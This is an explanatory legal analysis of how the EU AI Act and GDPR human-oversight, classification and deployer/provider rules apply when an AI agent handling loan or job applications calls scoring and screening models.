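# Human Oversight Requirements When AI Agents Orchestrate Other AI Systems

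## What does the law mean by human oversight, and what does an agent change?

In laws on artificial intelligence, human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, which are subject to strict obligations because of their intended purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes such systems, and its examples include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and CV-sorting software for recruiters. An older rule in European data protection law has a similar aim. It restricts decisions made by a computer alone and, in some cases, lets the person affected have a human intervene.

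Lawmakers mostly wrote these rules for a person using one system. For example, a loan officer enters an application, a model returns a score, and the officer decides what to do. Companies now give parts of the officer's job to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions, such as calling other software. If an agent requests the score and acts on it, a person may never see it.

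### A loan application, step by step

Suppose that a lender lets an agent handle applications for personal loans. Each application goes through five steps:

1. The agent collects the documents, asks the applicant for whatever is missing, and extracts income, rent and existing debts.
2. It calls the scoring model of a credit bureau, which is a separate company. A scoring model estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt.
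3. It calls the lender's own affordability model, which works out whether the instalments fit the applicant's budget.
4. It drafts a decision with reasons: yes, no, or a smaller loan.
5. It sends the letter.

A recruiter's agent does much the same with job applications. It gathers the CVs and calls a screening model, which ranks or filters applicants. It then books interviews with the top applicants and sends the rest a rejection.

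An agent makes a tool call when it sends a request to another program or model and uses the answer, as when it calls the bureau's model. The agent is usually built around a large language model, which writes the request as structured text. Ordinary software sends the request and adds the answer to the text the language model uses to work out the next action. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, calls tools or other agents, and combines their results. If the lender's agent hands the document checks to a second agent, that second agent is a subagent.

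Lenders can automate credit decisions without agents. A conventional program can call the same two models. It fetches the bureau's score, refuses the applicant if the score is below 500, and otherwise runs the affordability check and prints the letter. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts such programs as automated decision-making even if they contain no AI. (The Supervisor, or EDPS, is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions.) The programmer fixes the order of steps in advance, so an auditor can work out from the code what will happen to any applicant once the scores are in.

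An agent starts with a goal and a set of tools. When assessing a loan application, it may run the affordability model first, find that the bank statements contradict the payslip, ask for another document, query a second credit bureau, or give the credit score little weight because the applicant moved to the country last year. The agent can take different steps for two applicants with the same figures.

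Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five traits of an agent: it plans, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself (by sending an email or making a payment, for example), and adjusts its plan to the results. They treat tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. The lender's conventional program calls the same models as an agent would, so tool use does not distinguish the two. They differ in that a programmer decides beforehand which models the program calls, in what order, and how it uses the answers, whereas an agent decides these things during the case.

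The word "agent" also covers systems with different degrees of freedom, from those that need a person to confirm every action to those that need no confirmation at all. A cautious lender could hard-code the two model calls and the cut-off and leave only the correspondence to the agent. The credit decision would then be about as predictable as before.

### Three duties under one name

People use "human oversight" for three different duties, and a company can fulfil one while neglecting the rest.

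Article 14 of the AI Act places a design duty on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables people to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate". A credit bureau that provides a scoring model would have to make it possible for someone to understand a score and set it aside, but this duty does not cover whether anyone at the lender does so.

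The Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. People can have formal authority to oversee a system but little opportunity to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers could override the result. According to the EDPS, the advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The law firm DLA Piper describes the same problem in companies where a governance document keeps a person "in the loop" but the actual workflow leaves that person little time.

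Human review is narrower than either of these. A person examines one decision and has the power to change it. The duty to provide it comes mainly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a person's involvement from the start for some automated decisions and only at the affected person's request for others. Good design and competent staff do not by themselves entitle a refused applicant to have the file reopened. Conversely, a lender could reopen every refusal that an applicant contests and still miss a fault that affects thousands of people who never complain.

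The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, treats these matters separately. The EDPS notes that the institutions' data protection rules and the AI Act both provide for human intervention, but "in different contexts". The checklist includes appeals by affected people among the general controls and covers operators who can intervene in a separate part. For these operators, the EDPS asks for an explicit power to override in the job description, a way to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and a maximum workload per shift. The EDPS says that none of this is a legal test, but it is more concrete than most of what the statutes offer.

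The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, do not support taking a lender's system out of the high-risk class just because a person is at the end of the process. As the law firm Freshfields interprets them, the Act requires human involvement in systems already in that class. The degree of involvement can at most help a company argue that its system does only limited or preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision.

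### Before, during or after

Oversight also differs by when the person acts. With in-the-loop oversight, the system does nothing until a person agrees. The lender's agent drafts the refusal, then a loan officer reads the file and releases the letter. The agent waits at an approval gate, a point where an agent must stop until a person, or another designated checker, permits the next action. With on-the-loop oversight, the agent sends letters without waiting for approval, while someone watches the cases and can step in or pause the system. After-the-fact oversight begins once the letters have gone out. It includes appeals and audits of past cases. For audits, the EDPS checklist suggests sampling a fixed share of the logs, such as 10 per cent, with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

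People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply it to any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into an automated system "at strategic points", which would include a supervisor at a dashboard. The narrower sense is more useful for a lender because it depends on whether the letter can go out without a person's consent.

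The EDPS considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. An appeal can reverse a loan refusal three weeks later, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat the loan was for. The EDPS also asks that oversight be "meaningful" and "effective". Meaningful oversight improves decisions and is more than a formality, while effective oversight has a tangible good effect on outcomes. The two definitions overlap a good deal, and both rule out the officer who releases every letter unread.

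*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) supports gates where a person accepts or rejects a proposed action and the system logs the answer, but warns that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". One loan can involve dozens of actions, most of them as routine as fetching a payslip. Even the letter of Article 14 hardly requires a person to review them all, given the words "appropriate and proportionate". The lender has to choose which actions need a person's approval, and with an agent it has to choose before it knows exactly which actions there will be.

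### What the rules take for granted

The rules fit best where there is a known system, a known user, a visible output and a moment of decision. The lender's agent makes each of these conditions somewhat harder to meet.

Nannini and colleagues report that earlier legal scholars found the AI Act's assumptions of discrete technical artifacts, static risk profiles and fixed roles for the companies involved to be under strain. The lender's compliance staff may have tested the agent with one bureau's score and the in-house affordability model. If the agent can also query a second bureau, some applicants will get a decision based on a combination that nobody tested. Under the EDPS checklist, institutions should re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make the operators' training obsolete. An agent's combination of tools can change from one case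 to the next without an update to trigger that re-evaluation.

Article 14 assumes that natural persons receive the system's output and oversee it. The usual aids, such as the confidence scores and plain-language summaries of reasons that the EDPS recommends, suit human readers. When an agent calls the scoring model, these aids go to software instead. A warning that the score is unreliable for the newly self-employed becomes part of the agent's input and may or may not affect the result. The bureau may not know that its customer has replaced its loan officer with an agent, and it is hard to say who then counts as the deployer.

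The loan officer used to see the score but may now see only the finished letter or a summary that the agent wrote. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14(4) naively presupposes that overseers can follow the relevant behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse an agent's actions. This criticism seems right for an agent with unrestricted internet access, but it is too strong for the lender's agent, because the lender can log every tool call with its result and can easily hold back a letter. However, a log that shows a score of 540 followed by a refusal would not show how much the score contributed to the refusal.

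The moment of decision is the hardest to find. Suppose the score comes back low, the agent asks for a guarantor, and the applicant gives up. Nobody has refused anything, so a human check on refusal letters is never triggered. In the recruiter's case, the screening model may cut 200 applicants to ten before a person looks at the list. The EDPS says that the output of systems that only recommend already contains a series of intermediate steps and decisions. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it wants the deployer to treat the system as if it operated autonomously.

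An agent may also control whether a person sees a difficult case. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that finds a conflict between a claimant's declared income and income records. It says the system should alert an operator and hand over to them where necessary. It adds that a system without an explicit mechanism for this may continue even when it detects high uncertainty. A lender that wants such cases to reach a loan officer would do well to write the trigger into ordinary code rather than leave it to the agent's discretion.

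Some of these problems predate agents. When a conventional program rejects every loan applicant below a cut-off score, it also keeps the score out of view, and no person makes the decision. But the lender knows where in the process the cut-off applies and can require human review before it. When an agent chooses the steps, the right point for that review can differ between applicants.

### From when the EU duties apply

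The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in credit and hiring do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with the duties for the other uses in the Act's Annex III. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

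The legislators justified the delay partly by citing a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* research note, only one such standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management. The standard meant to cover human oversight was still in development.

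Under the amendment, the Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bureau's existing scoring model could therefore stay outside these duties for years, while an agent that a lender first puts into service in 2028 would not be exempt. Because the provision refers only to significant changes in design, it is arguable whether the Act would apply to an old model that a new agent begins to call.

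None of this postpones the GDPR, which the AI Act expressly leaves unchanged. A lender that runs such an agent today must already give applicants any human review that data protection law requires.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk site, that the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and it usually counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface. If it also meets the test for a high-risk system, the high-risk duties apply. Nannini and colleagues regard the lack of a separate category as deliberate because the Act regulates systems, not architectures, and they find that an agent satisfies every element of the Act's definition of an AI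 system. The Commission is more guarded and calls its considerations "only preliminary at this stage".

The 2026 amendment added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. Among the uses in Annex III, that list currently applies only to biometric systems. Whether the Act covers an agent that grants loans or rejects job applicants still depends on the general definition of an AI system.

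## Do an agent and the model it calls count as one AI system or two?

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an agent and the model it calls can count as both one AI system and two. The credit bureau's scoring model is a high-risk AI system on its own, and it can also be part of a larger high-risk system that includes the lender's agent. The high-risk duties apply to the scoring model either way. The question matters more for smaller parts of the process, such as the software that reads payslips. This software might be exempt from the high-risk duties on its own, but it can lose that exemption once an agent uses it in a loan decision.

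### Classification by intended purpose

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and the European Commission regards the list as exhaustive. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, and point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection.

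Point 5(b) does not cover a model that assesses only companies, from their balance sheets, even if the calculation is much the same. It also would not cover a system intended solely for special leisure or travel loans, because the Commission does not regard these as an essential private service. It does cover an agent that handles personal loans whatever their purpose.

Providers classify their own systems before placing them on the market or putting them into service, and market surveillance authorities supervise these classifications. The draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 are meant to help both groups, but they are not binding. The European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

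There appears to be no final version as of early December 2026, so the passages on agents could still change. The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, the Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of the year. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, an earlier law-firm briefing, mentions no formal timeline, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect.

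### When several systems count as one

Suppose the lender buys a document reader, a scoring service, an affordability model and a letter generator from four suppliers and connects them through an orchestrator. Each supplier could argue that its own product decides nothing.

In paragraph 75 of the draft, the Commission treats AI systems that form part of a more complex system as a single system for classification if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This expressly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component that could claim an exemption on its own cannot do so if the overall system influences key aspects of the decision. Influence is material when it affects the substance of a decision and thereby its outcome, whether a person or a machine decides.

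Under paragraph 76, a strictly procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. The high-risk rules do not cover components that are put into service independently and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose. A calendar tool that books interviews with candidates the recruiter has already chosen would probably qualify. Technical separation is not enough, because a document reader can run on its own server under its own contract and still supply the income figure on which a refusal depends.

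Paragraph 90 is harder to reconcile with this. It repeats the rule on joint outputs, then adds that a component also loses its exemption if it is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would remove the exemption from every AI tool that an agent calls within an Annex III use, even the calendar tool. But the paragraph also refers back to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, when it presumably means paragraph 75. Careless drafting therefore seems likelier than a deliberate second, much stricter rule.

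### Why adding a person does not help

Freshfields read the draft to mean that a loan officer's signature does not take the lender's agent out of the high-risk class. This is because, under paragraph 70, the Commission looks only at whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and a person's involvement does not change that purpose. If human oversight removed a system from the class, a provider could avoid the oversight duty by promising oversight. Under paragraph 71, human involvement can count only as evidence that one of the exemptions in Article 6(3) applies.

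The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe) doubts that the draft follows its own rule. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the group argues that some examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can remove high-risk status. It also wants the guidelines to address automation bias more fully, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

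One of the examples is open to this criticism. The Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. A hurried case handler may read only the summary, and an omission from it could then change the decision. The exemption therefore depends on how staff behave, which the tool's provider may never see.

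### The exemptions and the bar on profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with an Annex III use if the system is intended for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured documents into structured data or detecting duplicates;
- improving the result of a completed human activity, such as clarifying the text of a decision that a loan officer has already made;
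- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files before the assessment begins.

Any one of these is enough, but the Commission interprets them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Sorting applications by type can be procedural, but scoring them or labelling information as "useful" or "less useful" is not. An improvement must not change anyone's legal or economic position. A system that compares a loan officer's refusals with past ones may flag a discrepancy but must not derive new criteria from the old cases and propose a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions could be narrower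 than many providers expect.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of these exemptions. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age alone is not necessarily profiling, because profiling requires some prediction, assessment or judgement. A credit score predicts how reliably a person will repay, so the bureau cannot claim that its scoring model only does preparatory work for the lender. The same applies to a screening model that ranks job applicants by suitability.

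The bar on exempting systems that profile people fits the purpose of the exemptions, which are for systems that do not affect the substance of a decision. A profile, by contrast, already contains a judgement about a person. The bar applies even if that person is not the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might otherwise be exempt because it detects patterns in decisions, but it loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters.

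A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, which the Commission encourages deployers to check before they buy. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

### Facts and case-specific advice

The draft uses two chatbots to show when the Commission considers a tool that assists a decision-maker high-risk. Both answer questions from a case handler who decides on a person's benefits. One supplies existing facts, such as the applicant's age. The Commission exempts it because it does not assess whether those facts make the applicant eligible, and the case handler must review the information. The other answers legal questions about the particular application. It is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision, even though the case handler remains responsible for the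 outcome.

The same distinction would apply to a loan officer's AI assistant. It could report that an applicant has worked for the same employer for 14 months and, on request, display the lender's general policy on short employment. But if it concluded that this applicant's employment was too short under the policy, it would be evaluating the case. Under paragraph 108, a tool that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role and is not preparatory.

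A chatbot built on a large language model can often give factual answers and advise on whether to approve a loan in the same conversation, depending on what the loan officer asks. The provider would need to limit the product to factual answers in practice as well as in its description. Calling it an "information assistant" would not be convincing if it readily answered "Should I approve this?"

### The lender's system, part by part

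The Commission has not published a classification of an agent like the lender's, so the following result is a rough application of the draft to the loan example.

| Component | On its own | In the lender's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Outside the high-risk class or exempt if it only extracts data | Probably part of the high-risk system, because its figures feed the assessment |
| Scoring model | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles people | High-risk |
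| Affordability model | High-risk if it is an AI system | Part of the high-risk system if it is an AI system |
| Orchestrator | High-risk if intended to assess loan applications | High-risk |
| Letter writer | Outside or exempt if it only words a finished decision | May stay outside if it is genuinely separate |

The document reader is the most debatable entry. Extracting data from a payslip is close to the Act's example of a narrow procedural task, and the Commission exempts tools that translate benefit applications. But the affordability model relies on the extracted income, so an extraction error can directly turn an approval into a refusal. That makes it hard to meet paragraph 76's condition that the component must not feed outputs with a material influence on the case.

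If the reader's main purpose is to detect forged payslips, it falls under a different exception, because point 5(b) excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The Commission extends this exception to tools whose output also serves the credit assessment. A tool that can stop an application with a fraud alert may therefore be subject to fewer requirements than one that copies figures from a payslip. It is unclear whether the exception still applies when the fraud tool is part of an agent that paragraph 75 treats as a single system.

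The Commission defines creditworthiness as both the ability and the willingness to pay, so the affordability model is covered if it tests whether instalments fit a budget. If it only subtracts rent, debts and instalments from income, it may not be an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. The status of simple statistical models is disputed. CADE reports that CDT Europe opposes suggestions to exclude systems based on linear or logistic regression, because they can still have serious effects in credit scoring.

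The orchestrator is easier to classify because it drafts a specific recommendation to approve the loan, refuse it or offer a smaller one. Adding the interest rate to its tasks would not change its classification, because a system that combines pricing with a credit assessment falls under point 5(b), although one used only for pricing does not.

A lender has a better argument if it hard-codes the credit decision and uses an agent only for correspondence. The Commission excludes applicant support from point 5(b), even when the system tells applicants how an answer may affect their chances, as long as the system takes no part in the assessment. An agent that sees a low score and decides to ask for a guarantor has probably gone beyond applicant support.

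The letter writer's position depends on who made the decision. If a loan officer did, the tool may only be improving a completed human activity. If the orchestrator did, there is no such activity to improve, so the lender would need to argue that the letter comes after the assessment and cannot affect it. That argument is plausible if a separate program turns a fixed decision and fixed reasons into a letter, but much less so if one language model settles the decision while composing the letter.

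### General-purpose agents and terms of service

A lender may also buy an agent sold for general office work. Paragraph 12 of the draft makes it hard for the provider to argue that it never intended the agent for loan decisions. If the provider presents the agent as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

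Prohibiting a use in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude it from an agent's intended purpose. Suppose the terms prohibit credit decisions, but the provider's website shows the agent approving a loan and the sales staff offer to connect it to credit bureaus. The intended purpose depends on all of these materials, including those that promote the prohibited use. The Commission wants providers to describe limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all their materials.

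BSA, the business software industry's association, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. It wants the Commission to take contractual restrictions into account and give examples of sufficient ones. It also argues that a customer who chooses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk use should be responsible for the resulting system.

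The claim about elimination seems exaggerated, because a provider can still exclude high-risk uses if it does so consistently. The request for examples is more reasonable. Agents are appealing because they can handle many tasks, and a provider needs to know how far it can advertise an agent as general-purpose before its exclusion of high-risk uses stops being credible.

### Where a system ends when the agent chooses its tools

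Paragraph 75 works well against deliberately splitting one AI system into several. Horion, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, considers it a helpful signal for agentic and orchestrated systems and says it closes off "artificial segmentation". Horion thinks classification must reflect the combined impact of the system "as deployed".

An agent may choose its tools during each case, so the deployed system may not be the one the provider classified. Suppose the lender's agent can search a directory of tools and, for one applicant, finds an AI translation service for foreign payslips. The draft does not make clear whether the translation service is now part of a high-risk system.

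The Act's definition of intended purpose favours counting the tools that the agent's provider foresees in its documentation and configuration. Counting every tool the agent can reach would include services whose providers have never heard of the lender, while counting only the tools used in a particular case could produce a different system for each applicant. Counting the foreseen tools works if the agent can use only an approved list. If the agent can choose tools from an open directory, the provider can classify the agent by its purpose but cannot say which components the combined system contains.

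BSA objects that paragraph 75 treats the developer of a component as the developer of the larger system. This overstates the paragraph, which classifies the combination but does not name its provider. The objection is stronger against paragraph 90, under which the component itself loses its exemption. The translation company cannot know, when it classifies its product, that an agent will later use it for a loan. Article 25 of the Act sets out when a company further down the chain takes over the provider's duties.

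The consultation responses also disagree about material influence. BSA wants objective thresholds that would exclude standard tools for summarising and supplying reference documents, and tools whose outputs need substantive human interpretation. The Commission already exempts some summaries. Excluding everything that needs interpretation would reopen the loophole that paragraph 70 closes, because a lender could say that almost any recommendation needs interpretation. According to CADE, CDT Europe argues that a system that materially influences a decision should stay in the high-risk class even if it appears to meet one of the conditions for an exemption.

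In its commentary *EU AI Act Part 6*, the software vendor Airia calls for more worked examples of combined systems, agents and the limits of the exemptions. The request is reasonable, since paragraph 75 deals with agents in a single sentence. Further advice may follow. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 16 November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible work stream.

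## Who is the deployer when an agent calls a scoring or screening model?

The lender is the deployer of its agent, whether it built the agent or bought it. It is less clear whether the lender also deploys the credit bureau's scoring model when the agent calls it. An example from the European Commission suggests that the bureau is the model's deployer. This matters because a deployer must assign people to oversee a high-risk system. A provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must also document it and assess its compliance before anyone uses it.

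### Using a system "under its authority"

Article 3(4) of the AI Act, reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a deployer as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that uses an AI system under its authority. "Agency" here means a public body. Software is none of these, so an AI agent cannot be a deployer, however autonomously it acts. Article 3(3) uses the same list for providers, so an agent that sets up a subagent does not become the subagent's provider either.

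The Act does not define "under its authority". When a loan officer clicks a button, the lender is the deployer because the officer acts on its behalf. Much the same reasoning applies when an agent sends the request, because the lender gave the agent its goal, its login and its permission to use the bureau's service, and can withdraw all three. If the lender's authority covered only the calls an employee had chosen, it could avoid its duties by giving the agent more freedom. The same reasoning applies to a subagent that the lender runs. But if another company's agent checks the documents, that company uses its own agent under its own authority, and the lender only receives the result.

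Having authority over an agent does not necessarily mean having authority over the model it calls. One way to identify the model's deployer is to ask who could carry out a deployer's duties, such as overseeing the system, monitoring it and suspending its use. A recruiter who subscribes to a screening model hosted by its supplier sets the job criteria, uploads the CVs and decides when to run the model, so the recruiter can do most of what the Act requires of a deployer. By contrast, a lender that buys a credit score sends an applicant's details and receives a number. The credit bureau holds the repayment records, runs the same model for all its customers, and is the only party that can see how the model behaves.

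### The bureau as deployer of its own model

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples on its AI Act help desk site, describes a credit agency that deploys a scoring system and shares the scores with a third party, which uses them to decide on loans, mortgages, or access to housing, healthcare or telecommunications. The Commission says the system falls under point 5(b) of Annex III even if someone other than the deployer uses the score to make a decision. In the loan example, the agency would be the deployer of the scoring model, and also its provider if it developed the model for its own use.

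The example is about classification. It means that a bureau's system can be high-risk even if the bureau itself grants no credit. The example relies on the division of roles without explaining it, but the Act's rules on scope are consistent with that division. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union", so under the Act one company can deploy a system while another uses its output.

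The Act defines instructions for use as information from the provider to the deployer. If this division makes the bureau both, the lender has no claim to the instructions as a deployer and might never see a warning that scores are unreliable for the newly self-employed. The bureau would also have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires from deployers of credit-scoring systems, although it may know little about how each lender treats its applicants.

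### One lender, several roles

The draft guidelines treat linked systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. If the scoring model is part of the lender's combined system, the lender might seem to deploy the scoring model too. But that rule only determines whether the high-risk duties apply. It does not put the bureau's model under the lender's authority. The rule and the credit-agency example are compatible if a company can have a different role for each system:

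- For the bureau's scoring model, the lender is a user of the output.
- For the combined loan system, which includes the agent and the affordability model, the lender is the deployer, because it decides which cases the system handles and whether to keep it running.
- If the lender also developed the combined system, or had it developed, and put it into service under its own name, it is the provider of that system as well.

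On this interpretation, the lender must oversee how its agent uses a score but not how the bureau calculates it. This interpretation also means that using an agent can bring a lender under the Act. A lender uses no AI system of its own, and so is not a deployer, if its loan officers read purchased scores and decide by hand or if a program too simple to count as AI applies a cut-off to the scores. A lender that hands the assessment to an agent becomes the deployer of a high-risk system and must assign people to oversee that system.

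A court could also find that the lender and the bureau both deploy the scoring model, since the definition does not limit a system to one deployer. This would be more plausible if the lender could adjust the model or ran a copy on its own servers. These roles do not determine who must offer an applicant human review under data protection law, which places its duties on a "controller".

### Four arrangements

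The table below applies the definitions to four ways an agent can become involved in a loan application. It is an interpretation, because the Commission has not assigned the roles for such agents.

| Arrangement | Provider of the agent | Deployer of the agent | Deployer of the scoring model | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender builds the agent | Lender | Lender | Bureau | Whether the lender deploys the scoring model too |
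| The lender buys the agent | Vendor, unless the lender takes over under Article 25(1) | Lender | Bureau | Which changes make the lender the provider |
| The agent finds a scoring service at run time | Lender or vendor, depending on who built the agent | Lender | Operator of the service | How to obtain the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires |
| A consumer's own agent applies | Company that markets the consumer's agent | No one, if the use is purely personal | Bureau, if the lender requests a score | When help for the applicant becomes an assessment |

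The recruiter's agent differs mainly in the fourth column. The recruiter will usually be the deployer of the screening model, because it supplies the CVs and criteria and controls each run.

### The lender builds the agent

A lender is more likely to build its agent by adding instructions, tools and rules to a rented general-purpose model than by training its own language model. Building the agent this way is enough to make the lender a provider, even if it never sells the agent, because Article 3(3) covers anyone who develops an AI system, and "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. The lender is also the provider if it hires a contractor to build the agent and puts it into service under its own name.

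Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model's provider has duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and the lender has the high-risk duties for the agent. The model's provider does not become the provider of the loan system just because its model writes the tool calls.

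The bureau should expect some of its customers to be agents. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". A bureau that designed a score for credit cards should consider that an agent might use it for a mortgage.

### The lender buys the agent

If the lender buys a finished loan agent, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The lender can still become the provider later. According to the European Commission, Article 25(1) can give a provider's obligations to a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party that does one of three things:

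- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

A lender could trigger the rule on names by presenting the vendor's agent to customers as its own. In that case, the parties can allocate the obligations differently by contract. It is unclear how much branding triggers the rule, so it would be sensible to do this before the agent sends letters in the lender's name.

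A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. Suppose the vendor assessed its agent with one bureau, and the lender connects a second bureau whose scores use a different scale. The lender remains a deployer if the vendor's assessment covered additional bureaus, but may have become the provider if it did not and the agent now misreads scores. New written instructions could have the same effect, for example if they tell the agent to refuse incomplete applications instead of asking for the missing documents.

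An agent's behaviour may also change without anyone editing it, as it accumulates memory or adjusts to feedback. Nannini and colleagues describe distinguishing expected adaptation from substantial modification as a compliance problem specific to agents. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. Such drift probably would not turn the lender into the provider, though, because Article 25(1) refers to someone who makes a modification.

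The rule on changes of purpose matters most for general office agents. Under the draft guidelines, if the vendor does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent is high-risk from the start and the vendor remains its provider. If the vendor does exclude those uses and a lender uses the agent for loans anyway, the lender has changed the agent's purpose and becomes the provider.

The vendor's exclusion would also leave the lender with all the duties of a provider but without the documents it needs to fulfil them. In the text of the July amendment from the Council of the EU (2026), Article 25(2) requires an original provider to cooperate with the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to do this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed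 into a high-risk one. The lender can avoid this situation by reading the vendor's terms before choosing the product.

### What suppliers must tell the provider

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The duty does not apply to tools and components that a supplier makes public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models.

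Under this rule, a lender that built its own agent can ask the bureau for any information it needs to comply, because it is the provider of a loan system. Using the bureau's scores would not by itself entitle it to the instructions for use. The lender might ask how accurate the scores are for different groups of applicants, or ask to be told when the bureau updates its model.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, interprets the duty as covering only requests tied to a specific obligation under the Act. The more an input affects the system's risks, the more information the provider should be able to request. On this reading, a lender could request a lot of information from a credit bureau but very little from a service that checks postcodes.

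A bureau may regard its performance data as a trade secret, and the supplier's duty is not meant to compromise trade secrets. Schnurr therefore suggests publishing general information, sharing sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement, and giving the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. However, Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator or third party instead of the provider.

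Article 25(4) is awkward to apply when a lender has bought its agent from a vendor. The bureau, as supplier, owes its duty to the provider, which is the vendor, but the bureau's contract may well be with the lender. Read literally, the article requires an agreement between the vendor and the bureau, even though they may never have dealt with each other.

Schnurr finds a similar problem with language models inside bought products, and proposes that information should pass along existing contracts until it reaches the provider. In the lender's case, it would have to go from the bureau to the lender and then to the vendor. Schnurr also proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, in which case the bureau would have no duty to the vendor.

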